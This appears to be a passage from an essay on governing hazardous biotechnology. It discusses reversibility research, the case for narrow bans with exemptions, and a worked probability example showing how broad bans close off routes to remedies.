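None of these measures is enough to protect against a self-spreading organism that could kill millions before anyone had a remedy. Liability comes too late, a grant doesn't stop a careless laboratory, and learning from use would mean waiting for the disaster.

Technology can make some releases easier to reverse. Sandberg describes Safe Genes, an American military research programme that has looked for ways to block gene editing or undo its effects after an accidental release. Other researchers want to give modified organisms a different genetic code so that they can't exchange genes with natural ones. Such methods could turn some hazards into mistakes that people can correct, though they won't help against someone who deliberately leaves them out.

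For the hazards that remain, a state may have to forbid the dangerous act itself. It can still limit the damage from a mistaken ban by keeping the ban narrow. The American pause on gain-of-function experiments did less damage than it might have because researchers could apply for exemptions and most vaccine work could continue. A state could also pay outside scientists to look for remedies that the ban is blocking, since the officials who enforce a ban have little reason to investigate the harm it does.

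Suppose there are six possible routes to a remedy, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of success. If all six are open, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent. A narrow ban that closes only the most dangerous route reduces this to 83 per cent. If cautious officials write the rule so broadly that it closes five routes, the chance falls to 30 per cent.
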